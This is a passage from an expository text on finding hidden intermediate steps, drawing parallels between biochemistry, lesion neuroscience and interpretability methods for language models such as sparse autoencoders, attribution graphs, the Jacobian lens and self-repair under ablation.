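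A proton on one side of the membrane is chemically identical to a proton on the other. The energy is stored in the difference between the two sides, so no chemist could have purified it.

The most persuasive experiments supplied the proton difference without the electron chain. In 1966 André Jagendorf and Ernest Uribe soaked membranes from chloroplasts, where plants carry out photosynthesis, in acid, then moved them to an alkaline solution in the dark, and the membranes made ATP. In 1974 Efraim Racker and Walther Stoeckenius built artificial sacs containing a light-driven proton pump from a bacterium and the ATP-making enzyme from beef heart. The sacs made ATP when exposed to light, though they had none of the electron carriers that supposedly formed A~B. Allchin argues in *How Do You Falsify a Question?* that a set of such demonstrations, rather than a single crucial experiment, resolved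 the dispute by justifying a new set of questions. Some disagreement continues, and *A protet-based model* proposes a different account of the coupling.

A complete list of the compounds in a mitochondrion, with their concentrations, would have refuted all the claimed discoveries, so those claims were access errors. The list would not have corrected the assumption behind them, that the intermediate must be a compound. It would have included the proton concentration on each side of the membrane, but a biochemist looking for A~B had no reason to compare the two. The search therefore failed mainly because of a conceptual error, which biochemists' success with glycolysis had encouraged.

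### Storing many variables in few numbers

Complete access solves the problem of intermediates that are too short-lived to collect, as in glycolysis, but the difficulty with oxidative phosphorylation remains. The intermediate there was a difference in protons across a membrane. An intermediate result in a transformer can similarly be a pattern across many activations, which may have no entry of its own in the list of readings.

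One reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose two activations have to indicate which of three topics a text is about. The network assigns each topic an arrow in the plane, spaced 120 degrees apart: law is (1, 0), music is (−0.5, 0.87) and food is (−0.5, −0.87). The activations are the sum of the arrows for the topics present. To recover a topic, a later component multiplies each activation by the matching number in that topic's arrow, adds the two products, and replaces a negative total with zero.

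| Topics in the text | Activations | Law | Music | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Music | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Food | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Law and music | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two activations can represent three topics as long as only one topic occurs at a time. When two occur together, the network recovers both at half strength, and when all three occur, they cancel out. Superposition therefore suits features that seldom appear together. Recording only the first activation, however precisely, would not reveal a "law neuron", because that activation responds to all three topics.

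A real network has much more room. In a space of 10,000 dimensions, two directions picked at random typically overlap by only about 0.01, where 1 means identical. A network can therefore use far more than 10,000 directions with little interference between any two. Williams and colleagues note that many researchers now think language models store features this way. If so, a complete recording contains all the features without identifying them.

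### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Researchers have two main ways of recovering the variables. One is to train a probe for a variable they already have in mind. To look for the topic of law, a researcher collects activations from many texts, labels each text as legal or not, and fits a weight to every activation so that the weighted sum is high for legal texts and low for others. If the sum also sorts new texts correctly, the activations contain information about whether a text is legal. In the example above, weights of 1 and 0 would work for texts on a single topic.

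A probe can find only what the researcher names in advance. A perfect test for A~B would have had the same limit, since it could have shown a biochemist only whether A~B was present.

A network may not use the information that a probe finds in its activations. Hu and colleagues cite two 2021 studies of language models. Ravichander and colleagues found that models encode some linguistic properties they do not need, and Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily track how much the information matters to the model's behavior. Researchers usually test whether a network uses the information by removing or changing it and checking whether later computations change as expected.

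The other way is the sparse autoencoder, which needs no labels in advance. It is a small separate network that rewrites each activation vector *h* as a weighted sum of directions from a long list:

*h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₘ*d*ₘ

The weights *a* can't be negative. Training adjusts the directions *d*, and the rule that computes the weights, to make the following quantity as small as possible on average:

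(reconstruction error)² + λ(*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₘ)

The number λ controls the penalty for using directions. This penalty makes most weights zero for any given vector, so a few directions have to account for that vector. Researchers hope these directions match the features the network uses, since those are probably sparse too. They then label each direction by reading the passages of text that activate it most strongly. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (October 2023) used this method to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer.

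The hope can fail, as the three topics show. If the autoencoder's list contains only their three arrows, it has to describe (0.5, 0.87) as law plus music, with weights that add up to 2. If the list also contains an arrow at (0.5, 0.87), a single weight of 1 is enough, so the autoencoder will prefer it. This extra arrow might be a real feature, such as copyright in songs. It might also be nothing more than two topics that happened to turn up together in the training texts. Researchers see something similar in practice, which they call feature splitting: as Williams and colleagues describe, they get more or fewer features, of finer or coarser grain, depending on their own choices, and have no principled way to pick among the results. (Separately trained autoencoders can also disagree about individual features.)

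Williams and colleagues also point out that researchers use "feature" both for something inside the model, such as a direction, and for the property it represents, such as positive sentiment. Researchers can therefore find a direction without knowing what it represents. An autoencoder provides a candidate intermediate step, but researchers still have to show that the network uses it.

### From Dallas to Austin

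In the best-known attempt to find missing intermediate steps in a model's activations, researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about which city is the capital of Dallas's state. The model correctly finished it with "Austin". A person would work out that Dallas is in Texas, then recall the capital of Texas. The model might do the same, or it might have memorized the link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences, and its output would be identical either way.

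*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) looked for the Texas step with a cross-layer transcoder, a tool introduced in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues). This relative of the sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce the output of the model's MLP layers, using 30 million sparsely active features in place of the original neurons. The resulting "replacement model" approximates the original. Wherever the two differ, the researchers add an "error node", which nobody can interpret, to make up the difference. They also copy the attention patterns from the original run and hold them fixed.

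The team then calculated how much each feature raised or lowered the others on this one prompt. They discarded the features and connections that contributed little, and grouped related features by hand. In the resulting diagram, called an attribution graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". The graph includes the Texas step even though the word appears in neither the question nor the answer.

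A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about the original, so the team tested it by changing the features in Claude itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened but the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model output something other than a capital.

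In the most telling test, the team ran the same question with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas question, suppressed the "Texas" features, and activated the "California" ones. The model answered "Sacramento". Other substitutions also worked, though some needed a stronger intervention when the replacement was not a US state.

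A successful substitution can mislead because the patch may act through a pathway that is inactive in normal runs. That seems unlikely here because the "Texas" features are active without any intervention, and they weaken when the "Dallas" features do. The researchers also chose their labels and groups before they ran the tests. However, some of the agreement between the tests and the graph is automatic. The method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer have to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on the changes in the model's answers.

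The model also uses a shortcut, in which some connections run directly from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features. It uses this shortcut and the route through Texas at the same time, so asking which one it uses wrongly assumes there is only one. Lindsey and colleagues found several parallel routes on almost every prompt they studied.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that its method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and that the published examples were chosen from the successes. Even in those examples, according to the paper, the method uncovered only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and the diagrams simplify what it found. One of the features grouped under "Texas", for example, responds to text about the state's law and government, which has little to do with the question about Dallas.

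Some of this shortfall has a cause similar to one in the search for A~B. An attribution graph can contain only the kinds of things its makers built into it, mostly features. Because the researchers copy the attention patterns and hold them fixed, the graph cannot explain why an attention head moved information from one word rather than another. If that selection is the crucial step, the graph will omit it, even though every number behind it was recorded. Ameisen and colleagues' tool makes other steps far easier to find by limiting in advance what can count as an intermediate step.

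Within those limits, the method can correct a mistaken expectation. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to write a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and Claude ended the second line with "rabbit". They had expected it to improvise the rhyme when it reached the end of the line. Instead, they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and can't tell whether the model had no plan in the others or their tool missed it. Where they did find a plan, they didn't have to guess it first, as they would have with a probe.

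*ADAG* (2026) notes that Arora and colleagues have since reported very similar two-step circuitry, including the Texas step, in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model. People had interpreted all of those graphs by hand, so *ADAG* automates the process for a set of questions about capitals by grouping the features into 64 clusters and having a language model describe them. Automation can make labeling less tedious, but the labels are still interpretations that somebody has to test.

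### Reading words that the model does not say

A newer method does without a learned list of features. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for intermediate steps among the words that a model is disposed to say, whether or not it says them. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the residual stream at one layer would change the final layer, at the same position in the text and at later ones. This relationship is a matrix, called a Jacobian. The researchers average it over a thousand prompts:

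*J* = average of (change in the final residual stream ÷ change in the residual stream at this layer)

Gurnee and colleagues multiply an activation vector by *J*, then convert the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary, the same way the model converts its final vector. They average *J* over many prompts because a calculation on a single prompt would mix the model's general tendency to produce a word with its use of the concept in that prompt. An older method, the tuned lens, learns to predict the model's output from its intermediate layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to give the final answer rather than the steps leading to it, so it is of little use for finding those steps.

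Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". At intermediate layers, the lens listed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They then measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the activations contained and swapped the two amounts, leaving everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They tested such swaps on 50 questions of this kind, choosing replacements at random from the same category. The answer changed to match the replacement in 54 percent of trials on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

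Exchanging the animals took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than exchanging the answers directly, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it has the number. The "spider" direction might already contain some of the answer "8", so that exchanging animals also exchanges numbers, but then both exchanges should take effect at the same depth. Intermediate results also came before the answer in arithmetic. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens ranked 21 first, then 42 some layers later, and 49 only near the end.

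The same work contains some of the clearest evidence that a network can hold information without using it. Gurnee and colleagues built probes for the unspoken intermediate step on 90 questions and split each probe's direction into two parts. The smaller part, a combination of 25 directions from the lens, accounted for about 10 to 15 percent of the probe's variance. Swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61 percent of questions, compared with 28 percent for the larger part. The larger part's figure fell to 6 percent when the researchers also kept the smaller part from changing in response. Most of what a probe detects may therefore have little to do with how the model reaches its answer.

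Whether the model uses a piece of information can also depend on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, and swapped the direction for the language's name with that for another language, such as "Spanish" with "French". After this swap, the model said a Spanish passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The lens found "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks, but only some of them depended on it, so its presence was a poor guide to whether the model used it.

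The lens can also miss information that the model is using, which is a more serious problem for anyone looking for missing steps. The researchers showed the model text with line breaks at a regular width. To continue it properly, the model has to keep track of how long each line is, and it did break its own lines in about the right place. But the lens showed no numbers, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties had no effect on where the lines ended. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared in the lens, the model answered 46, and the same swap changed its answer to 65. The model represented the length in both cases, but while it was only breaking lines, the length was in a form that the lens does not detect.

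These results need more independent testing. Gurnee and colleagues work at Anthropic and studied mainly Anthropic's own models, whose internals outsiders cannot inspect. Anthropic sought outside opinions and collected them in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The commentators include Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of consciousness that inspired much of the work. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they mention that the report changed while they were commenting on it, partly in response to their questions. Such criticism is useful, but it doesn't replace repeating the experiments. *J-Space*, an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model. The method is simple enough for others to replicate much more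 of the work.

Failed exchanges are harder to interpret than successful ones. A failure might mean that the model took a shortcut, like the one from Dallas to Austin. It might also mean that the lens's direction for a word poorly matches the concept the model uses, especially since the basic lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. Exchanges worked badly for small numbers, for example. Gurnee and colleagues say that the model may calculate with small numbers outside the part of its activity that the lens captures, or may represent them in directions that do not line up with the words. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens produces mostly noise. There may be nothing there that the model could put into words, or the lens may fail to find it. The researchers have every activation from those layers but do not yet know which explanation is correct.

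## Is recovery after damage still a problem in a network whose weights are fixed?

An animal keeps changing after a lesion. The wound swells and heals, neurons adjust their excitability, and the animal finds new ways of doing what it could do before. The result of a lesion experiment therefore depends on when the experimenter tests the animal. If the test comes late, a lost function may have returned, and the experimenter may conclude that the function never needed the damaged part. Distant regions may still be disrupted if the test comes early, and the experimenter may wrongly attribute their functions to the damaged part.

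Eye movements show why testing long after damage can mislead. In primates, the frontal eye field in the cortex and the superior colliculus in the midbrain both connect directly to the brainstem circuits that move the eyes. Electrically stimulating either one produces a saccade, a quick jump of the eyes. According to Bell and Bultitude, an animal that permanently loses one of these structures has only temporary trouble with saccades, but losing both causes lasting trouble. An experimenter who destroyed one structure and waited long enough would therefore find normal saccades.

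The danger of testing soon after a brain lesion has been controversial since 1875, when Brown-Séquard suggested that some of the deficit comes from the lesion's distant effects. *Diaschisis* (Carrera and Tononi, 2014) describes his emotional debate at the French Society of Biology with Charcot, who defended localization. The neurologist Constantin von Monakow later named these distant effects diaschisis, from Greek words for splitting across. *A Discussion of a Case of Paradoxical Ipsilateral Hemiparesis* dates his first use of the term to 1902 and his settled definition to 1914. That definition had four elements: a focal lesion, a loss of excitability elsewhere, a broken connection between the two places, and a gradual return to normal.

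For the next fifty years neurologists used diaschisis to explain almost any symptom that a lesion could not account for, including some that probably came from swelling. Brain scans in the late 1970s showed that remote regions do become less active, but this matched patients' symptoms mainly when the lesion lay beneath the cortex. One patient with a stroke in the thalamus had global amnesia and reduced metabolism in a distant part of the cortex. After cortical strokes, the opposite side of the cerebellum often becomes less active with no clear effect on behavior. Interest has revived now that researchers can measure changes in the connections between regions, though *Prevalence and Imaging Correlates of Cerebral Diaschisis After Ischemic Stroke* notes that estimates of how often diaschisis occurs still vary widely. Carrera and Tononi warn that it is hard to distinguish the end of diaschisis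 from vicariation, in which intact areas take over the lost function, because the patient improves in both cases.

### Silencing a region and destroying it

Neuroscientists can now silence a region for minutes or hours instead of destroying it, which gives the brain little time to reorganize. This lowers the risk of testing late but raises the risk of testing early, as Bence Ölveczky's laboratory discovered by accident. Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* describes how the team injected muscimol, which temporarily shuts off neurons, into the motor cortex of rats that had learned to press a lever in a certain pattern. The rats could no longer produce the pattern. One injection damaged a rat's cortex, so the team decided to destroy the area with a toxin to see whether the effect was the same.

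In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy, Wolff and colleagues trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Muscimol severely disrupted the skill in all five rats they tested. They later destroyed the motor cortex of one of these rats, and ten days after the operation it pressed the lever as well as before. It had not practiced in between, so relearning could not explain the recovery.

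The team found the same discrepancy in zebra finches. A small region called Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC, a region thought to generate the timing of the song. After the team silenced Nif with muscimol injections, five finches sang within about 20 minutes, but their songs had broken down into variable, unstructured sounds like those of young birds. Injections slightly nearer to HVC had no such effect, so the drug leaking into HVC was not the cause. But when the team permanently destroyed Nif in five other finches, the birds' songs were close to normal as soon as they resumed singing two days later. From the injections alone, a researcher would have concluded that Nif produces an essential part of the song.

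To find out what happened in those two days, Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC while they destroyed Nif on the same side of the brain. In the four birds whose lesions were large enough, spontaneous activity in HVC collapsed at once and recovered over the next few hours. The birds began to sing again after about an hour, sometimes badly, and by the second day their songs were reliably normal. The timing of HVC's activity during song also recovered, mostly overnight. A computer model provided a possible explanation. Without Nif's input, many simulated HVC neurons could not reach the threshold for firing, so the chain of activity that produces the song stopped early. When the neurons adjusted their thresholds, the chain ran to the end again.

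Nif therefore seems to supply excitation that HVC has adapted to, much as a network component can supply a constant that later units depend on. In *Complications of Brain Manipulations*, Giulio Tononi, who was not involved, told The Scientist that one could have suspected such distant effects, but that nobody had shown them so explicitly. Not every disturbance causes them. *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* reports that 200-millisecond light pulses aimed at Nif's fibers in HVC left the songs of four finches unchanged, but a short pulse is a much milder intervention than silencing all of Nif.

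Recovered behavior does not show that the original mechanism has recovered. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* describes finches in which experimenters permanently muted many of HVC's inhibitory neurons. The birds' songs were badly disrupted for 30 to 90 days and then became highly similar to the originals, although some HVC activity was still abnormal.

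### Compensation within a single run

A network with fixed weights does not heal, so there is no risk of testing it too late. However, an ablation therefore shows only the acute effect, which was the misleading one in the finches. Hu and colleagues compare the two cases directly, because in both the result depends on how the rest of the system responds as well as on what the missing part did.

Researchers separate these contributions by measuring two effects. The direct effect of an ablation is the change in the output when everything downstream stays at its original value. The total effect is the change when everything downstream can respond. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of an attention head that directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token. If later components did not respond, ablating the head would lower the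 logit by 0.5. Suppose it falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is the difference:

self-repair = total effect − direct effect = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

The difference can also be negative. If the logit fell by 0.7, later components would have lowered it by another 0.2, which Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage. This is the closest thing in a network to diaschisis, but it does not fade over time.

Researchers first found self-repair in the indirect-object-identification circuit of GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 144 attention heads. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues found that some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and others use this to steer later heads away from that name. Three "name-mover" heads then attend to "Mary" and raise its logit.

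*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three of those name mover heads only reduced the margin of the "Mary" logit over the "John" logit from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight other heads, which Wang and colleagues had named backup name movers, roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

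Wang and colleagues suspected that this redundancy came from dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of a network at random. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues showed that dropout is not necessary by finding self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family trained without it. They ablated the model's layers one at a time on 1,209 factual prompts. They expected each ablation to lower the logit of the model's top choice by at least the layer's direct effect, since it would also deprive later layers of information. At most layers, the logit fell by less than that. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which tend to lower this logit, also lowered it less. At middle layers, these two responses restored about 70 percent of what the ablation had removed.

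Both responses can hide an ablation, but they are quite different, as McGrath and colleagues showed with two toy models. In each, the output is *x* plus whatever a later component adds. Normally *x* equals some input, say 3, and the ablation sets it to 0. In the first model, the later component always adds −*x*, so the output is 3 − 3 = 0 before the ablation and 0 − 0 = 0 after it. In the second, the later component normally adds nothing but adds 3 when *x* is ablated, so the output is 3 both before and after. An experimenter who measured only the change in output would find zero in both models, even though the later component erases *x* in the first and replaces it in the second.

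Because whole layers are large components and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text, Rushing and Nanda ablated individual attention heads in several model families on ordinary text from a training dataset. Self-repair still occurred, but it was partial and very noisy. For the same head, it could be nearly absent on one token and exceed the head's original direct effect on another, so that ablating the head improved the prediction.

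Some self-repair comes from normalization, which researchers had usually treated as a technicality. Before a transformer converts its final residual stream into logits, it divides the stream by a number proportional to the stream's overall size. An ablation often shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the ablated head contributed 0.5 of it, and the divisor shrinks enough to make everything left 1.02 times as large. The new logit is 1.02 × 14.5 = 14.79. The loss is about 0.2 instead of 0.5, even though no later head or neuron has compensated for the ablation. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalization accounts for possibly 30 percent of self-repair.

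Rushing and Nanda traced another part of self-repair to small sets of neurons in the last MLP layer that erase an earlier signal, and erase less of it when it is weaker. These neurons differ from prompt to prompt. For one head they studied closely, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16 percent of the tokens. They also saw the backup name movers moving names by themselves in other kinds of text, so "backup" describes what these heads do in one task. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

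### Dormant backups or standing opposition

Two papers from 2026 disagree about what happens when a component compensates. Gong and colleagues treat backups as dormant components that become important once others are gone. They look for them with conditional co-ablation, or CoAx. The experimenter first chooses a primary set, such as the three name movers. They then ablate every other head twice, once with the primary set in place and once with it removed, and rank the heads by how much the effect of losing them has grown:

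score = (size of effect with the primary set removed) − (size of effect with it in place)

Gong and colleagues prove that some backups are invisible without a comparison of this sort. A made-up network with three components, *p*, *b* and *n*, shows why. Each has the value 1 in normal runs, nothing reads *n*, and

output = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

| Ablated (set to zero) | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
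| *p* | 1 |
| *b* | 1 |
| *n* | 1 |
| *p* and *b* | 0 |
| *p* and *n* | 1 |

In the intact network, *b* and *n* have the same activation, and neither ablating nor slightly changing either of them affects the output, so no score based on these measurements can tell them apart. But the double ablation shows that *b* is a backup and *n* is useless. Complete access is enough to distinguish them, since anyone who has it can remove *p* first or read the formula, but the proof shows that one cannot rely on measuring each component separately and adding up the results.

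In GPT-2 Small, CoAx ranked a documented backup above another head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads instead of the name movers, with similar damage, lowered CoAx's figure to 40 percent, so the backups respond to the loss of these particular heads and not to damage in general. The backups also made up for part of the loss, since holding them at their normal outputs after the name movers were removed lowered the margin between the names by a further 0.57.

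The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared CoAx's rankings with directly measured repair in twelve tests involving four kinds of heads. The two agreed better than chance in eleven tests, but the average agreement was only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the components that compensate for an ablation already oppose the signal in the intact model, in proportion to its strength, rather than becoming active only afterward. In an illustration from Rushing and Nanda, one component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by adding −0.7, so the pair adds 0.3. Ablating the first component also removes the −0.7, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1.

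A single ablation cannot distinguish this from a component that switches on, so Ahmad and colleagues weakened the signal by degrees. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and gave each true statement a false twin that differed in one detail. In each model they found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that carry slightly more than half of the model's preference for the right verdict. They then set the core to various values and expressed each value as a dose:

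dose = (value set − midpoint) ÷ (normal value − midpoint)

The midpoint lies halfway between the core's values on the two twins. Suppose a core neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false twin, so the midpoint is 4. On the true statement, the normal value of 6 is a dose of 1, the uninformative value of 4 is a dose of 0, and the twin's value of 2 is a dose of −1. Zero ablation gives a dose of −2, which goes further than swapping in the twin's value. If another pair has the values 5 and 4, zero ablation gives a dose of −9. The same ablation therefore disturbs one prompt far more than the other, which adds to the difficulty of choosing a replacement value.

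At each dose, the researchers measured how much a later unit contributed to the right verdict, by replacing its activation with the one from the twin. They propose that the contributions follow a straight line:

contribution = own part + slope × dose

A unit with an own part of 0.1 and a slope of −0.4 contributes −0.3 in a normal run, 0.1 when the core carries no information, and 0.5 when the core has the opposite value. Someone who saw only the first and last values would think the unit's role had reversed, but it follows the same rule in all three cases. Ahmad and colleagues call units with negative slopes counterweights and units with positive slopes relays.

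The tests covered 81 later units, mostly single neurons, whose output weights relate to words such as "true" or "wrong". The slope of contribution against dose was reliably different from zero in 68 of them, 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses, with a typical error of 9 percent of the unit's range. The slopes were steeper in units whose input weights lined up with what the core writes, which suggests that the coupling exists before any intervention. In GPT-2 Small, the intervention could reach ten heads in the indirect-object circuit, and seven of them followed the law, all as counterweights.

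The law has a narrow scope. Ahmad and colleagues studied mainly one task, at one token, and they claim a straight line only for doses between −1 and 1. The response levels off beyond −1, and ordinary ablations can produce doses well past that, such as −2 and −9. They acknowledge that their test shows a smooth response but doesn't rule out other smooth curves. Normalization explained at most 4.5 percent of the compensation they checked, much less than Rushing and Nanda's figure, but swapping a neuron's value for its twin's doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream the way deleting a head does.

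### What would decide between them

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A unit with an own part of 0.4 and a slope of −0.4 contributes nothing in a normal run and 0.4 when the core carries no information, so it is dormant in a normal run while obeying the linear law exactly. CoAx would rank it as a backup, because the score measures only how much a component's effect grows, whether gradually or all at once. The backups in Gong and colleagues' data may have responded gradually, since they contributed more as the researchers removed one, two and then three name movers.

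Nor does either label suit the backups in GPT-2 Small very well. Before any ablation, they already favor "Mary" by 0.57 logits as a group. They are therefore not strictly dormant, and they don't oppose the right answer on balance, though the name movers may hold them below what they would otherwise contribute. (This figure is a direct effect, while Ahmad and colleagues measure total effects, so the two sets of results do not contradict each other.)

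*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) divides self-repair by source. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues ablated the ten heads that contribute most to retrieving the right name in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 Small, and the rest of the network made up for 0.97 logits of the resulting drop. Of this, 0.32 came from copy-suppression heads, which normally lower the logit of a name that the model is about to repeat and now lowered it less. Another 0.51 came from the remaining heads and MLP layers, which on balance added more than before, and normalization accounts for the rest. A component that adds more might also be following a fixed line, but this breakdown cannot show whether it is.

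Weakening the name movers in small steps from their normal strength, and tracking each backup separately, could show whether the backups always oppose the name movers or switch on only after damage. If the opposition is always present, the backups should respond from the first step. If they switch on, they should do nothing until the signal falls below some threshold. It should even be possible to estimate the slope of each backup's response without any ablation, because the name movers' strength varies naturally from prompt to prompt. The heads that already follow the linear law favor constant opposition, at least for small disturbances. But three of the ten heads in GPT-2 Small did not follow it, and normalization can make up part of the loss without any opposing component, so the evidence does not establish that self-repair has a single explanation.

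How strongly one model recovers from damage is a poor guide to how strongly another will. Gupta and colleagues compared models from the Pythia family after removing the same 0.5 logits of direct contribution from each. The smallest, with 410 million parameters, recovered slightly more than it had lost, while the largest, with 12 billion, recovered only about 0.12 logits. They found that the smaller model had much more suppression in normal runs, and therefore more to release.

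### Training after removal

The older kind of recovery returns as soon as somebody trains the damaged network further. For example, suppose a network adds the outputs of two components, which multiply an input *x* by the weights 1 and 0. Only the first component contributes to the output, which equals *x*. If the first component is removed and each step of further training closes half of the remaining gap between the second weight and 1, that weight goes from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and the second component soon reproduces *x* almost perfectly. A test at this point would correctly show that the retrained network does not need the first component, even though the original network did.

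The same can happen to a concept removed from a network, if using it still improves performance on the training data. A test right after the removal shows only that the concept is missing for now. If the behavior returns, the network may produce it in a new way, as the finches with muted neurons apparently did with their songs.

Access helps a great deal here because researchers can keep a copy of the network from before the removal, whereas neuroscientists cannot return an animal to its state before a lesion. Researchers can use the copy to check what the second component originally did, or they can repeat the training with that component frozen and see whether the function returns somewhere else.

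Within a single run, a researcher can control almost everything. They can ablate a head, hold everything after it at its normal value, and then release the later components one by one to see which compensates. They can also fix the normalization. When Gong and colleagues did this, CoAx's accuracy rose from 94 to 98 percent, so rescaling had not produced their backups. But researchers still have to decide to run these tests and guess which components belong together, because they can't try every combination. Even CoAx requires the experimenter to name the primary set first.

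Rushing and Nanda ask whether a head with a large direct effect is important or irrelevant if the rest of the network completely makes up for its loss. Even a full set of measurements leaves this question open. The network uses such a head but can do without it. A researcher with complete access can establish both facts, but one who only ablates the head and reads the network's answer will learn only that the network can do without it.

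## What do lesions reveal in a machine whose every part is known?

Even if a lesion destroys exactly the intended part and nothing compensates for the loss, it may reveal little about what the part did. The psychologist Richard Gregory argued this from about 1960 on, and the radio with the supposed hum suppressor is his example. In *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, a conversation recorded in 2006, he argues that taking a part out of a machine leaves a different machine, in which every remaining part works in new surroundings. The noise shows how this new machine behaves, but the investigator wanted to know what the part did in the old one. Gregory accepted that, very broadly, vision is in one area of the brain and planning in another, but he objected to working out what each bit does by removing it.

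Suppose a network's output is the product of two components, which have the values 3 and 4 on some input. Setting either to zero reduces the output from 12 to 0, so each seems responsible for all 12. Together they seem responsible for 24, twice what the network produces. The measurements are exact, but it is a mistake to treat the drop in output as the component's own contribution.

With complete access, investigators can read the weights and find the multiplication. They can also measure a part's direct effect alone, which resolves Gregory's worry that the remaining parts work differently after a lesion. But the size of a change in the output still does not show what the part does.

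### A microprocessor as a laboratory animal

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a machine that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502. This processor ran the Apple I, and a nearly identical one ran an early Atari game console. A group called Visual6502 had removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and worked out how its 3,510 switching transistors connect. The group inferred another 1,018 transistors that only hold wires at a high voltage. A simulator built from this wiring diagram computes the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, accurately enough to run commercial games.

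Jonas and Kording used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviors. They damaged one transistor at a time by forcing its input high, so that it stayed switched on. If the system then failed to draw the first frame of a game, they counted that game as lost.

| Games lost | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

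(These figures add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has, so one of them must be slightly off.)

Disabling some of the 186 transistors in the second row stopped only Donkey Kong. By the reasoning that produced feeding centers, these would be Donkey Kong transistors. Jonas and Kording suggest this name but reject it, calling the finding "grossly misleading". The transistors form simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use. Donkey Kong is a program on a cartridge, written years after the chip went on sale.

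Suppose, as an invented example, that damaging such a transistor stops an adder from carrying a 1 from the fourth binary digit to the fifth. The chip still computes 3 + 4 = 7 correctly, because that sum doesn't need the carry, but it now computes 9 + 8 as 1 instead of 17. If Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that needs that carry before its first frame, only Donkey Kong fails. A fourth game that needed it would fail too, and the transistor would no longer seem specific to Donkey Kong.

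The type of damage also matters. A transistor stuck on keeps two wires permanently connected, while one stuck off never connects them. Both lesions are exact, but they could easily stop different games, just as different replacement values can give different results in a network.

The other analyses did little better, though several produced results that closely resembled those from brains. Jonas and Kording treated each switch from off to on as the equivalent of a neuron firing. A few transistors were strongly "tuned" to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but the five the paper shows have no direct role in setting it. A model that assumed transistors act independently failed badly at predicting the activity of 64 of them together, even though pairs of transistors were only weakly correlated. Average activity in parts of the chip showed rhythms like those of brain regions, but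 these were by-products of the computation and revealed little about how information flowed.

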